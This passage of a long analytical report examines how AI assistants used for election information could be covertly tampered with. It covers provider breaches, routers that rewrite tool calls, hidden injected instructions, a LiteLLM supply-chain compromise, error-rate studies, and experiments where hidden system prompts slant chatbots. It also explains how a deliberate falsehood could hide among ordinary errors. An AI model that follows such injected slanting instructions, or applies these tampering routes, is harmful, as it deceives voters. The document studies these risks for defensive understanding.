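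ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* names the three as Together AI, Phala and Novita. But Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* points out that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named them, although all three companies had published disclosures. Their explanations, as ENTER.CO relays them, are very different from one another:

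- **Together AI** said an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub, and that somebody used it to download stored samples of requests from June and July. Downloading old requests doesn't affect anybody's answers. ENTER.CO doesn't report whether the credential would also have allowed changes to the company's code.
- **Phala** said an attacker had compromised a server that processed requests for a model made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, on October 21 and 22 and possibly until November 8. Of the three, this intruder was best placed to change answers, because someone with full control of such a server can edit whatever goes in or comes out. Phala reported stolen credentials, and it isn't clear how much control the attacker had.
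- **Novita** said it had set up its routing wrongly, so that some requests for models by MiniMax, another Chinese company, went to MiniMax's own servers from May 28 to November 11. There was no intruder in this account. But for more than five months, some customers who had chosen one company were getting their answers from another.

If Novita's explanation is complete, the three companies that OpenRouter removed are not the same as the three that Dragos says attackers had entered.

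### The links sent to MiniMax

Dragos published its findings on November 19 without naming the Chinese developer whose systems had opened many of the bait links. Moore later told Reuters, in a report carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that it was MiniMax. He said that links sent through different providers were repeatedly opened two or three days later from a connection in Singapore. This happened only when requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models, which is good evidence that the cause lay in MiniMax's systems and not in the models. The Hacker News reports that links were opened from more than half of the bait requests sent to the company's models between July and October, and from about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention.

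MiniMax replied that a security system had collected links from messages that reached it through other providers and automatically opened some of the links to check for threats. It said that it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the stored links and had stopped the practice. It also said it had found no evidence, in the requests it examined, that third parties had seen conversations or answers.

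This could explain most of the visits, since companies do scan links for malware. It is a weaker explanation for what happened 24 days after Dragos sent one request, when somebody posted the link from that request in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so it concluded that the person was reading a saved copy of the whole request. That doesn't quite follow, because MiniMax admits to having stored links, and an employee could have copied this one from the stored list without having the rest of the conversation. Either way, at least the link had been kept for weeks. MiniMax's statement did not address the Feishu chat or later attempts to download private code mentioned in the requests. Moore could not tell who had made those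 attempts.

MiniMax could have changed answers without a break-in because it was generating them. Any developer can do this with a model it runs, but the customers in this case had often chosen a different company. Atlas Cloud, an American provider, sold access to MiniMax's models and had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep customers' data out of China. It has since stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax. Neither Dragos nor Reuters reports that MiniMax altered any answers.

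### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs openly published models for more than 10,000 business customers, and attackers breached it twice in one month. The company detected the first breach on October 6, 2026. According to its bulletin, as reported in Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), someone used internal credentials to read environment variables, settings that often contain passwords and keys, in a limited number of customer accounts. At that point, Fireworks had found no evidence that the intruder had reached models, training data or requests.

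The second breach began at an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. In a November 9 statement summarised by Inc. Russia, Fireworks said that the cloud company had a security problem on October 23, and that attackers used it the next day to enter Fireworks' development systems and run their own program there. Fireworks noticed the same day. The exposed material included datasets, model weights and billing details without card numbers. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, gives a similar list but links it to the first breach, so it is uncertain which intruder saw the weights.

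One customer was Notion, which makes software for notes and office work. The attackers obtained users' questions to Notion's built-in assistant and the assistant's answers. Notion said the leak affected less than 1% of workspaces, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026). TechCrunch, as quoted in UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, gives about 1% of users. These figures could both be right, since a workspace can have many users. Most of the records contained no names, but some questions included confidential information.

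These conversations came from Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. Fireworks sorted the questions by type for this feature. Notion also used Fireworks to generate some of its assistant's answers with open models. An intruder who controlled the machines generating those answers could have changed what Notion's users read without breaching Notion's own systems. Development machines are usually separate from the ones that answer customers, although new models may be transferred between them. It is unclear from the accounts of Fireworks' statements whether the intruder could have reached the machines that answer customers or replaced any model weights.

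They also list what the attackers took without saying whether anyone checked for changes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site in July, is more helpful. The company wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models", datasets or apps. A company can miss tampering, but readers at least know that this one considered the possibility.

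Fireworks told Notion about the intrusion on the evening of November 2 and at first believed it involved only artificial test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next morning, ten days after the break-in, and learned on November 8 exactly what the attackers had. If the attackers had been altering answers, Notion would have delivered the altered answers for those ten days.

Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, fared worse. It said that the attackers first obtained an access key it had given to Fireworks, then used credentials in the exposed data to publish a malicious extension, an add-on for programmers' software. The theft of information thus led to an integrity breach. Cursor blocked the last of the activity on November 1. Inc. Russia does not report that the attackers changed anything Cursor's assistant told its users.

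Fireworks thinks the attackers wanted money and may have planned to sell access to AI models. Such sales were common at the time. The security company Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that reported incidents between October and early November, though it found no single flaw or group behind them all. Wiz also traced keys stolen from two companies. Thieves used one company's keys to make about 800,000 calls to Amazon's AI service in 30 hours, and the other's to make about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. At list prices, the two companies' bills came to more than $100,000.

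Someone who sells stolen access benefits when the victim doesn't notice, so they have a good reason not to alter the chatbot's answers. The lack of tampering in these cases may therefore reflect the attackers' motives more than their abilities.

### Routers that change the text

Some intermediaries alter what passes through them. Help Net Security describes a study in which one of 28 paid routers and eight of 400 free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls. A tool call is an instruction that a model writes for a computer to carry out, such as a command to install a program. Such a router replaces the model's command with its own and keeps the format valid, so the customer's computer runs it. The system gives the customer no way to verify that the model wrote the command.

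That is about 4% of the paid routers and 2% of the free ones. One router began changing commands only after 50 normal requests, and another changed them only in sessions where the computer carried out commands without asking a person. A short test would have missed both, so the true numbers may be higher.

The figures cover code and don't show how many routers would rewrite an answer about an election. Rewriting such an answer would be easier, however, because a tampered command has to work when a computer runs it, while giving a voter the wrong deadline would only require replacing one date with another.

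Guo, Tang and Huang, who reported the altered models that send people to gambling sites, also describe an attack that does not alter the model. The attacker takes over a service that distributes access to a model and adds instructions before each user's question, so that the answers include hidden advertising or propaganda. They explain how this attack would work but do not measure how often it happens.

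The cheapest resellers seem especially risky. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that exploits free trial credits to sell access to Anthropic's models at 5 to 15% of the official price. Researchers at the identity company Okta warn that such a reseller sees every request and may quietly substitute a cheaper model. This may be common, since a blog post by gogoduck912 describes an audit of 17 popular resellers in which statistical tests suggested that nearly half were not running the model they charged for. The motive is to save money, but customers still get answers from a model they didn't choose.

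People can end up using a stranger's server without anyone having planned it. In the router study, the researchers set up weakly protected relay services on 20 internet addresses. Other people found these and built them into working routes, and the relays handled about two billion tokens, including traffic from 440 Codex sessions. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) describes a similar experiment with one decoy server. Strangers relabelled it with the names of popular models and listed it in directories of free AI services. Soon it received a real programming session, to which the researcher could have sent back any answer.

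Most of these services have few users, many of whom are programmers. Poison Claude had 881 users. People who use ChatGPT's own app don't go through these resellers. To mislead many people this way, an attacker would need to compromise a large router or the company that runs the model behind a popular app.

### Flaws in the software that runs models

An attacker can also look for a flaw in software that many companies have installed. In March 2026, according to Help Net Security, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a gateway program that passes requests between a company's apps and the models they use. They tricked the installation process into accepting their package in place of a genuine one. The code had access to every request and response on the affected systems, which was enough to change answers, although Help Net Security does not report that any were changed.

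Microsoft (2026) investigated intrusions into LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra, three programs used in AI systems. One of the attackers' aims, according to Microsoft, was to intercept the keys that administrators enter when they connect a model. In the Kestra case, the attackers ran commands on the server, collected data and installed a program that mines cryptocurrency.

In August 2025, Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws in Triton, an Nvidia program that many companies use to run AI models. An outsider without a password could have used the flaws to take control of a server running Triton, steal the models on it and manipulate their answers. Nvidia released a fix, and nobody had reported an attack that used the flaws at the time.

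Attackers can sometimes tamper with a chatbot without exploiting a software flaw. The security company Intruder found chatbots built with a tool called Flowise that their owners had left open to the internet, exposing their instructions and internal steps. It warned that a visitor could edit these steps, redirect the traffic or "poison" the responses. A small business might learn of the problem only when a confused customer reported it.

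Attackers do find servers like these. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoys that the company set up. Some attackers looked for keys to AI models and for the master keys of gateways. A master key would probably let them choose which model answers a company's users. Others installed a cryptocurrency miner once they could run their own commands.

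## How far people trust assistants to be neutral

A chatbot's false answer misleads only people who read and believe it. Surveys give a fair idea of how many Americans ask AI about politics, although news reports often misstate the numbers.

### Who asks chatbots about politics

The most quoted figure, 42%, is the share of US adults who search for information with chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots and that 86% of those users search for information with them. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew's report on the survey, also describes the 42% as a share of US adults. NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026) and Good Morning America mistakenly give it as a share of chatbot users. This halves the number of people involved, because 42%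 of chatbot users would be only about 21% of adults.

Fewer people use chatbots for news (13% of adults, or 27% of chatbot users). In a 2025 survey of six countries, the Reuters Institute at Oxford found that 6% of people got news from AI tools in a given week, twice the share a year earlier. But 60% of American adults in Pew's survey read the AI summaries above search results, so many people get AI answers without opening a chatbot.

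Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a survey of 5,273 adults from October 12 to 18. Only 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections (11% of those under 50 and 4% of those 50 and older). Most of these users asked where candidates stood on the issues, and 40% asked for suggestions on how to vote. The same share, including some of the same people, asked about registration, polling places or postal voting, or about 3% of all adults.

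The National Conference on Citizenship, a nonpartisan civic group, got a much higher figure. According to AFP, two in five Americans in its survey had used AI tools to look for election information. Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين* adds that the share was 28% two weeks earlier, and that the share asking about candidates for Congress or governor had risen from 14% to 25%.

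Differences in wording probably explain part of the gap between 8% and 40%. Pew asked about chatbots, while the National Conference counted anybody who had used AI for at least one election task, and some people may have counted reading a search summary. A rise of 12 points in two weeks is also suspiciously fast, even just before an election. Other surveys are closer to Pew's. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that in May, 15% of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. WXYZ's *Some young Michigan voters are turning to AI for political research* cites a study by political consultants in which 20% of AI users had asked it about politics or voting. If about half of adults use AI, that is roughly 10% of adults.

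### Three kinds of trust

A person can trust an assistant to get facts right, to take no side, or to be free of outside interference. These qualities don't always go together. For example, an assistant can be accurate but mention only one candidate's achievements, or be designed to be neutral but give a false answer because somebody edited its system prompt.

Most surveys ask whether people trust AI tools to get facts right. In the National Conference's survey, 40% trusted them with practical information such as when and where to vote. In Pew's February survey, 45% of people who don't use chatbots said a major reason was that they didn't trust them to be accurate. In 2024, about two-thirds of adults were not confident that AI tools gave factual information, according to the Associated Press' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*. Familiarity does not seem to have helped,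 since AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* found that Americans had become more pessimistic about AI as they used it more.

The National Conference found that 60% of people trusted AI tools only a little or not at all to be unbiased about candidates, while about 22% trusted them a great deal or a fair amount. People therefore seem to doubt chatbots' impartiality more than their knowledge of polling hours. The Center Square's *Poll* combined accuracy and neutrality in one question, and 57% of voters had little or no trust in chatbots to give "accurate and unbiased" information. We can't tell from that result whether they expected mistakes or partisanship.

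None of these surveys asked whether people thought somebody might have secretly altered an assistant. Pew Research Center's *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI* (2024) came closest, reporting that 20% of adults were confident that large technology companies would prevent misuse of their platforms to influence the presidential election. But the question was about companies such as Facebook, X, TikTok and Google, and misuse can include posting lies on an unaltered platform. In February 2026, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, which isn't the same as expecting a break-in. Nicole Mathew, a political scientist at Oakland University, told WXYZ that people fear AI companies might steer them because the companies have so much business before the government, but that would be steering by an assistant's owner.

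The missing question matters because each kind of distrust calls for a different precaution. Someone who thinks a chatbot leans left can discount its praise of Democrats, but that won't protect them if an intruder has made the chatbot give the wrong voter registration deadline.

### What people do with the answers

People use chatbots even when they doubt the answers. One voter told The Philadelphia Inquirer that relying on one "felt easier, but I am not sure that everything was correct." NPR describes Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. When he asked about immigration, ChatGPT described the Republican senator's record in some detail but said that her Democratic opponent had published less on the subject. Johnson could check a claim about a Senate vote by following a link, but he would have to repeat the search himself to check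 that a candidate had published little.

In Pew's October survey, 71% of the people using chatbots for the election used them to check things they had heard or read elsewhere. Because they use the chatbot as a fact-checker, they have less reason to check its answers against another source. An altered assistant could therefore confirm a rumour to people who were careful enough to question it.

People also seem to open the cited sources less often than they think they do. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, about a third of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked through to the sources. Pew tracked the browsing of about 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link in Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to pages that had a summary. The difference is very large, though the figures aren't strictly comparable, since Pew counted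 every search, including trivial ones, and people may take more care when deciding how to vote.

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked people to research and compare products using either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on a language model. People using the language model finished faster and chose about as accurately as the others when its information was right, but they tended to rely on it even when it was wrong. Coloured highlighting of doubtful passages helped them notice the errors. This works only if the system has some sign that a passage is doubtful, and an answer altered by an attacker might carry no such sign. The experiment shows how people handle wrong facts about products, but not how far a slanted answer would change their political views.

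### What providers promise

In October 2026 Prem and Kshirsagar of Princeton University compared the leading providers' election policies on four kinds of request: how to vote, live results, information about candidates and ballot measures, and producing campaign material. A provider can put data from a trusted source into the answer, answer neutrally, send the user elsewhere or refuse.

OpenAI mostly answers election questions within ChatGPT, using voting rules from Democracy Works and live counts from the Associated Press. Anthropic shows a banner that sends Claude's users to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service, and has Claude search the web for results. Google restricted most election questions in 2024 but now allows them, though it still relies heavily on sending people to outside sources. Prem and Kshirsagar found no election policy for Meta AI, Grok or Microsoft's Copilot. In 2024,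 after several states' chief election officials complained about false election information, X made Grok direct users to a federal website first. Prem and Kshirsagar found no later update.

OpenAI and Anthropic both define political neutrality. OpenAI says ChatGPT should not manipulate users or hide relevant facts or viewpoints to steer them. It says bias usually takes the form of personal opinions, one-sided coverage or charged language that escalates the user's own, and it claims its GPT-5 models show 30% less bias than earlier ones. Anthropic wants Claude to make the strongest case for most viewpoints on request, use neutral terms and present several perspectives where people disagree about facts or morals. Prem and Kshirsagar did not test whether these policies work. The definitions describe how a model should behave when it works as intended, so a company could follow them sincerely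 and still miss an unauthorised edit.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* tested one part of these promises. Reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter in New York and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but every chatbot except Gemini gave names when the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list matching their views. The liberal and conservative voters each got candidates who suited them, so this isn't evidence of partisan slant. But a voter in a hurry may see only the names the chatbot selects.

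### Error rates before the midterms

Several groups tested chatbots on election questions in 2026, and their error rates range from about 5% to 90%.

Innovating for the Public Good, a democracy research nonprofit, commissioned a study from the consultancy Dewey Square Group, which put real voters' questions to seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, published one study in May and another shortly before the election. For the first, it asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, including elections, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts, reports that experts judged more than 12,500 answers. The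 Brennan Center for Justice mainly tested whether chatbots would accept election conspiracy theories. The chatbots did not accept them, but MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) reports that about a third of their answers contained a factual error.

| Study | Answers tested | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, October | All questions | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
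| Same | All questions | A clear error or a misleading claim | 10.9% |
| Same | How to vote | Outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9% |
| Same | How to vote | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Brennan Center | Election answers, many about conspiracy theories | At least one factual error | 32.5% |
| Forum AI, May | Election questions, four chatbots | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
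| Forum AI, before the election | Election questions, eight models | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |
| Forum AI, May | Election questions, four chatbots | A failure of accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

In the October study, according to NPR, Claude and Copilot made three out of four of the clear errors. About a third of Claude's answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

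Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the testing through its application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send questions to Claude directly. Some safeguards might therefore have been inactive. The objection is reasonable, because features such as the TurboVote banner belong to the product and not to the model. The researchers replied that they had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on its website and found similar results. The comparison was internal, so outsiders can't easily judge it. Even if the answers were the same, a banner beside them could have made them less harmful by helping voters find the right date.

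### Why the figures differ

Longer answers fail more often if one mistake is enough. Suppose that each factual claim a chatbot makes has a 2% chance of being wrong, and that mistakes are independent of one another. The chance of at least one mistake in an answer with $n$ claims is:

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

This is about 6% for an answer with three claims and about 33% for one with twenty. The same chatbot could therefore look fairly reliable in one study and poor in another. The calculation is only a rough guide because real mistakes tend to cluster, but its results span much of the range from 5% to 40%.

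The questions differed too. Forum AI asked Claude why people should elect Don Davis, a congressman from North Carolina, and Claude credited him with another person's career as a school superintendent. Asking a model to list someone's merits gives it many chances to make mistakes. It also matters which products were tested. Forum AI's first study included Grok, which made an error in nearly 52% of its election answers, but the October study did not.

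The 90% figure is the easiest to misunderstand because Forum AI counted accurate answers with a partisan lean or a poor source as well as factual errors. Anchor Change wrote in its headline that the tools are "wrong 90% of the time", but the rate of factual errors in the same study was less than half that.

The studies agree more on what chatbots get wrong. Forum AI found more errors on voting logistics than on candidates, and the October study also found frequent errors on logistics. Language may also matter. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) examined gaps between languages, and MundoNow reports an average difference of 16% between English and Spanish on certain general questions.

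### How ordinary errors can hide a deliberate one

Suppose a monitoring group asks a chatbot one question about each state's voting rules, and 13.9% of the answers are wrong. The group will find about seven errors in 50 answers, or eight if an attacker changes the deadline in one more state. Chance alone would often move the count by two or three, so a total of eight gives no reason to suspect an attack.

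The individual errors wouldn't help much either, because a reader who had only the answer could not tell a mistake from sabotage. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave November 3 as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline. Someone who wanted to stop people from voting might choose this kind of error, or the one Claude made about Michigan. But there is no evidence that anyone tampered with either chatbot, and models often confuse an application deadline with election day.

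A political slant would be similarly hard to recognize as tampering. The bias Forum AI found in May leaned left in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and mostly right in Grok. If somebody pushed one of them a little further in its usual direction, users would probably attribute the change to the bias they already expected. If a voter reported the wrong Pennsylvania date, Google's staff would most likely correct it as one more error, without asking whether somebody had put it there.

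## How much a slanted assistant changes what people believe

A voter who reads a false or one-sided answer may not believe it, or may forget it by election day. Researchers usually measure the effect in online experiments, in which people state an opinion before and after talking to a chatbot. In most of the large experiments, the chatbot openly argues for one side. In others, people ask for information or advice, and the chatbot slants its answers without telling them, by choosing which facts to include and which to put first. Someone who had secretly altered an assistant would probably prefer a hidden slant, since open campaigning soon attracts attention, as Grok's replies about South Africa did. But there is far more evidence on open argument, and it gives a rough idea of how much a chatbot can change people's opinions.

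### Chatbots that openly take a side

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than people who had no such conversation. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

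Opinions about candidates seem harder to move. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to a press release on the study (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the average shift at 2 to 3 points out of 100, about a third of which remained after a month. They estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

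The effect was larger among people who started out on the other side. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The website The Doctor Will See You Now reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters only 1.51 points, and that similar experiments in Canada and Poland had 1,530 and 2,118 participants. Particle News' *Peer reviewed studies find AI chatbots sway voters more than campaign ads* puts the shift among opposition voters in those two countries at about ten points, but it only summarises other reports. Vargiu and Nai also mention a double-digit effect in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which most people had probably thought about less than Harris and Trump.

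*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points on average, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

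These effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much they gave.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also found that seven leading models shifted attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. The models were considerably more persuasive when arguing for a policy, which was the Democratic position, than when arguing against it. Together with the stronger pro-Harris result, this suggests that an attacker might shift opinion more easily in one political direction than in the other. But the benchmark covered only two issues, and it may be easier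 to argue for a policy than against one.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The most persuasive strategy in the 2025 UK study was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. Models given this instruction, which would fit in a line or two of a system prompt, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values did worse than using no particular strategy. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point, so an attacker would gain little from users' saved memories or personal data.

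An attacker with more resources could make a chatbot more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, had the chatbot write at least 12 drafts of every reply, and sent the draft with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small free model from about 6 points to 9, matching the effect of a much larger commercial model. Writing that many drafts takes a lot of extra computing, which a provider would probably notice, so the method would suit someone who runs their own chatbot better than an intruder in someone else's.

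The more persuasive models and methods also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims passed fact-checking. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a chatbot using every persuasive method at once would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average chatbot in the study.

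The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive, but this is a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In the later study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to short messages at human typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

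An attacker who wants to change opinions has little reason to make an assistant lie. A long list of true facts that all favour one side should work about as well, while false claims would add a risk of discovery. The exception is an attacker who wants people to believe one particular falsehood, such as a wrong registration deadline.

### Slant that people aren't told about

The first large experiment on undisclosed slant used a writing aid instead of a chatbot. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one answer. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards, even though they hadn't asked for an opinion and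 thought they were writing their own.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to a compromised assistant in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and had them chat with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The versions differed only in a hidden instruction that the researchers' software placed before each message, much as a provider's software adds a system prompt.

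In one task, people asked the chatbot about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Most began by asking what the subject was. They gave their opinion on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. On subjects that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot moved further to the right than those who used the neutral one. The regression coefficient was 0.98, so their odds of a larger shift to the right were about 2.7 times as high ($e^{0.98} \approx 2.7$).

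The liberal version had no extra effect on opinions about topics that liberals usually support, because the neutral version had already moved both parties to the left. So an assistant can change people's opinions even if nobody has told it to take a side, which would make it harder to measure the added effect of a deliberate change.

In the other task, people played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education by 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and gave the money to veterans and public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal version moved a similar amount the other way. Both shifts were about 8% of the budget, which is a lot for a conversation that averaged five exchanges. However, only half of the changes to individual budget items differed clearly from those people made after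 talking to the neutral version.

All three versions used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different things. The conservative one talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about fairness and the vulnerable. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this kind of framing can influence decisions without misinformation or open partisanship. Its 336 participants each used a chatbot to help them decide whether to change US defence spending. The chatbot was either neutral or one of two that framed the question around particular values. People who used a value-framed chatbot made significantly different budget choices from those who used the neutral one.

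Researchers at Yale studied the ordinary summaries of historical events that chatbots write in answer to simple questions. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that the summaries shifted people's social and political opinions, though nobody had designed them to persuade. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) adds that this happened even when the facts were accurate and the questions neutral.

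These experiments mainly concern framing. Leaving out a candidate's achievements or always listing a rival first would probably also shift opinions, but that is an inference. Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects, so it is unclear whether opinions people form this way last longer than opinions they are openly argued into.

### Noticing the slant

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of the people with a slanted chatbot said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. Noticing the bias didn't seem to protect them, since it influenced them about as much as those who didn't notice it. The groups were small, though, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. People who said they knew more than average about AI were somewhat less affected in a few of the comparisons.

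People are even worse at noticing false claims. In the debaters study, participants said whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

Whether a warning helps seems to depend on its content. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and voters in Lin's experiment shifted their views even though they knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot persuades people less if they think it is politically biased. A warning about bias would be more useful than a label that only identifies the text as AI-generated, but nobody can give one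 about a compromised assistant until someone discovers the compromise.

### How many people an alteration could reach

The number of people who receive altered answers depends on how many use the assistant, how many of them ask about the subject and how long the alteration lasts. For an alteration of up to a week, a simple estimate is:

$$N = U \times p \times \frac{h}{168}$$

Here $U$ is the number of weekly users, $p$ is the share who ask about the subject once a week, $h$ is how many hours the alteration lasts, and 168 is the number of hours in a week. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If 1% of them ask about the subject and the alteration lasts ten hours, the result is:

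$$1{,}200{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times \frac{10}{168} \approx 710{,}000$$

The table changes the duration and keeps the other assumptions the same. Two of the durations come from Grok's altered prompts, though Grok's audience may have been quite different.

| How long the alteration lasts | People who get an altered answer |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 71,000 |
| 10 hours | 710,000 |
| 16 hours (Grok's faulty update of July 2025) | 1.1 million |
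| 6 days (about the longest that Grok's February 2025 instruction can have lasted) | 10.3 million |
| 1 week | 12 million |
| 4 weeks | 12 million if the same people ask every week, 48 million if different people do |

The estimate assumes that questions arrive evenly through the week and that the alteration affects every answer on the subject. Either assumption could be far off. Questions about a candidate surge after a debate, and an attacker could wait for one. But a change to only some of the servers would reach fewer people. If it affected 16% of requests, as Anthropic's routing fault did in its worst hour, the ten-hour figure would fall to about 114,000.

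The 1% is a guess, and it affects the result as much as the duration does. It may be reasonable for a national election, since 8% of US adults were using chatbots for election information in October 2026, but it is far too high for one state's registration deadline. If one user in 10,000 asked about the deadline, a ten-hour alteration would reach about 7,100 people.

Multiplying the number of people who read a slanted answer by their average shift in opinion does not give the number who changed sides, because the same average can arise in different ways. Suppose 710,000 people read the answer and moved an average of 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. If everyone moved 2.5 points, only people who started within 2.5 points of the middle would change sides. That would be 2.5% of them, or about 18,000 people, if opinions were spread evenly over the scale, but very few voters were that close to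 undecided between Harris and Trump. If instead 5% of people moved 50 points and the rest did not move, about 36,000 people would have changed their minds substantially.

In the debaters study, 48% of people who at first opposed a position supported it after discussing it with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after discussing it with a human. The AI's figure is surprisingly high, but the topics were UK policies, on which people often have weak opinions, and some people would have changed their answers anyway.

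A single answer is also likely to persuade people less than a conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, some groups just read a 200-word message written by a model. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive, so reading one message had roughly two-thirds of the effect.

None of these scales helps much in estimating the harm from a false registration deadline. That harm depends on how many of the 7,100 people had yet to register, believed the date and did not check it elsewhere, which persuasion experiments don't measure.

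### Reasons to think the threat is small

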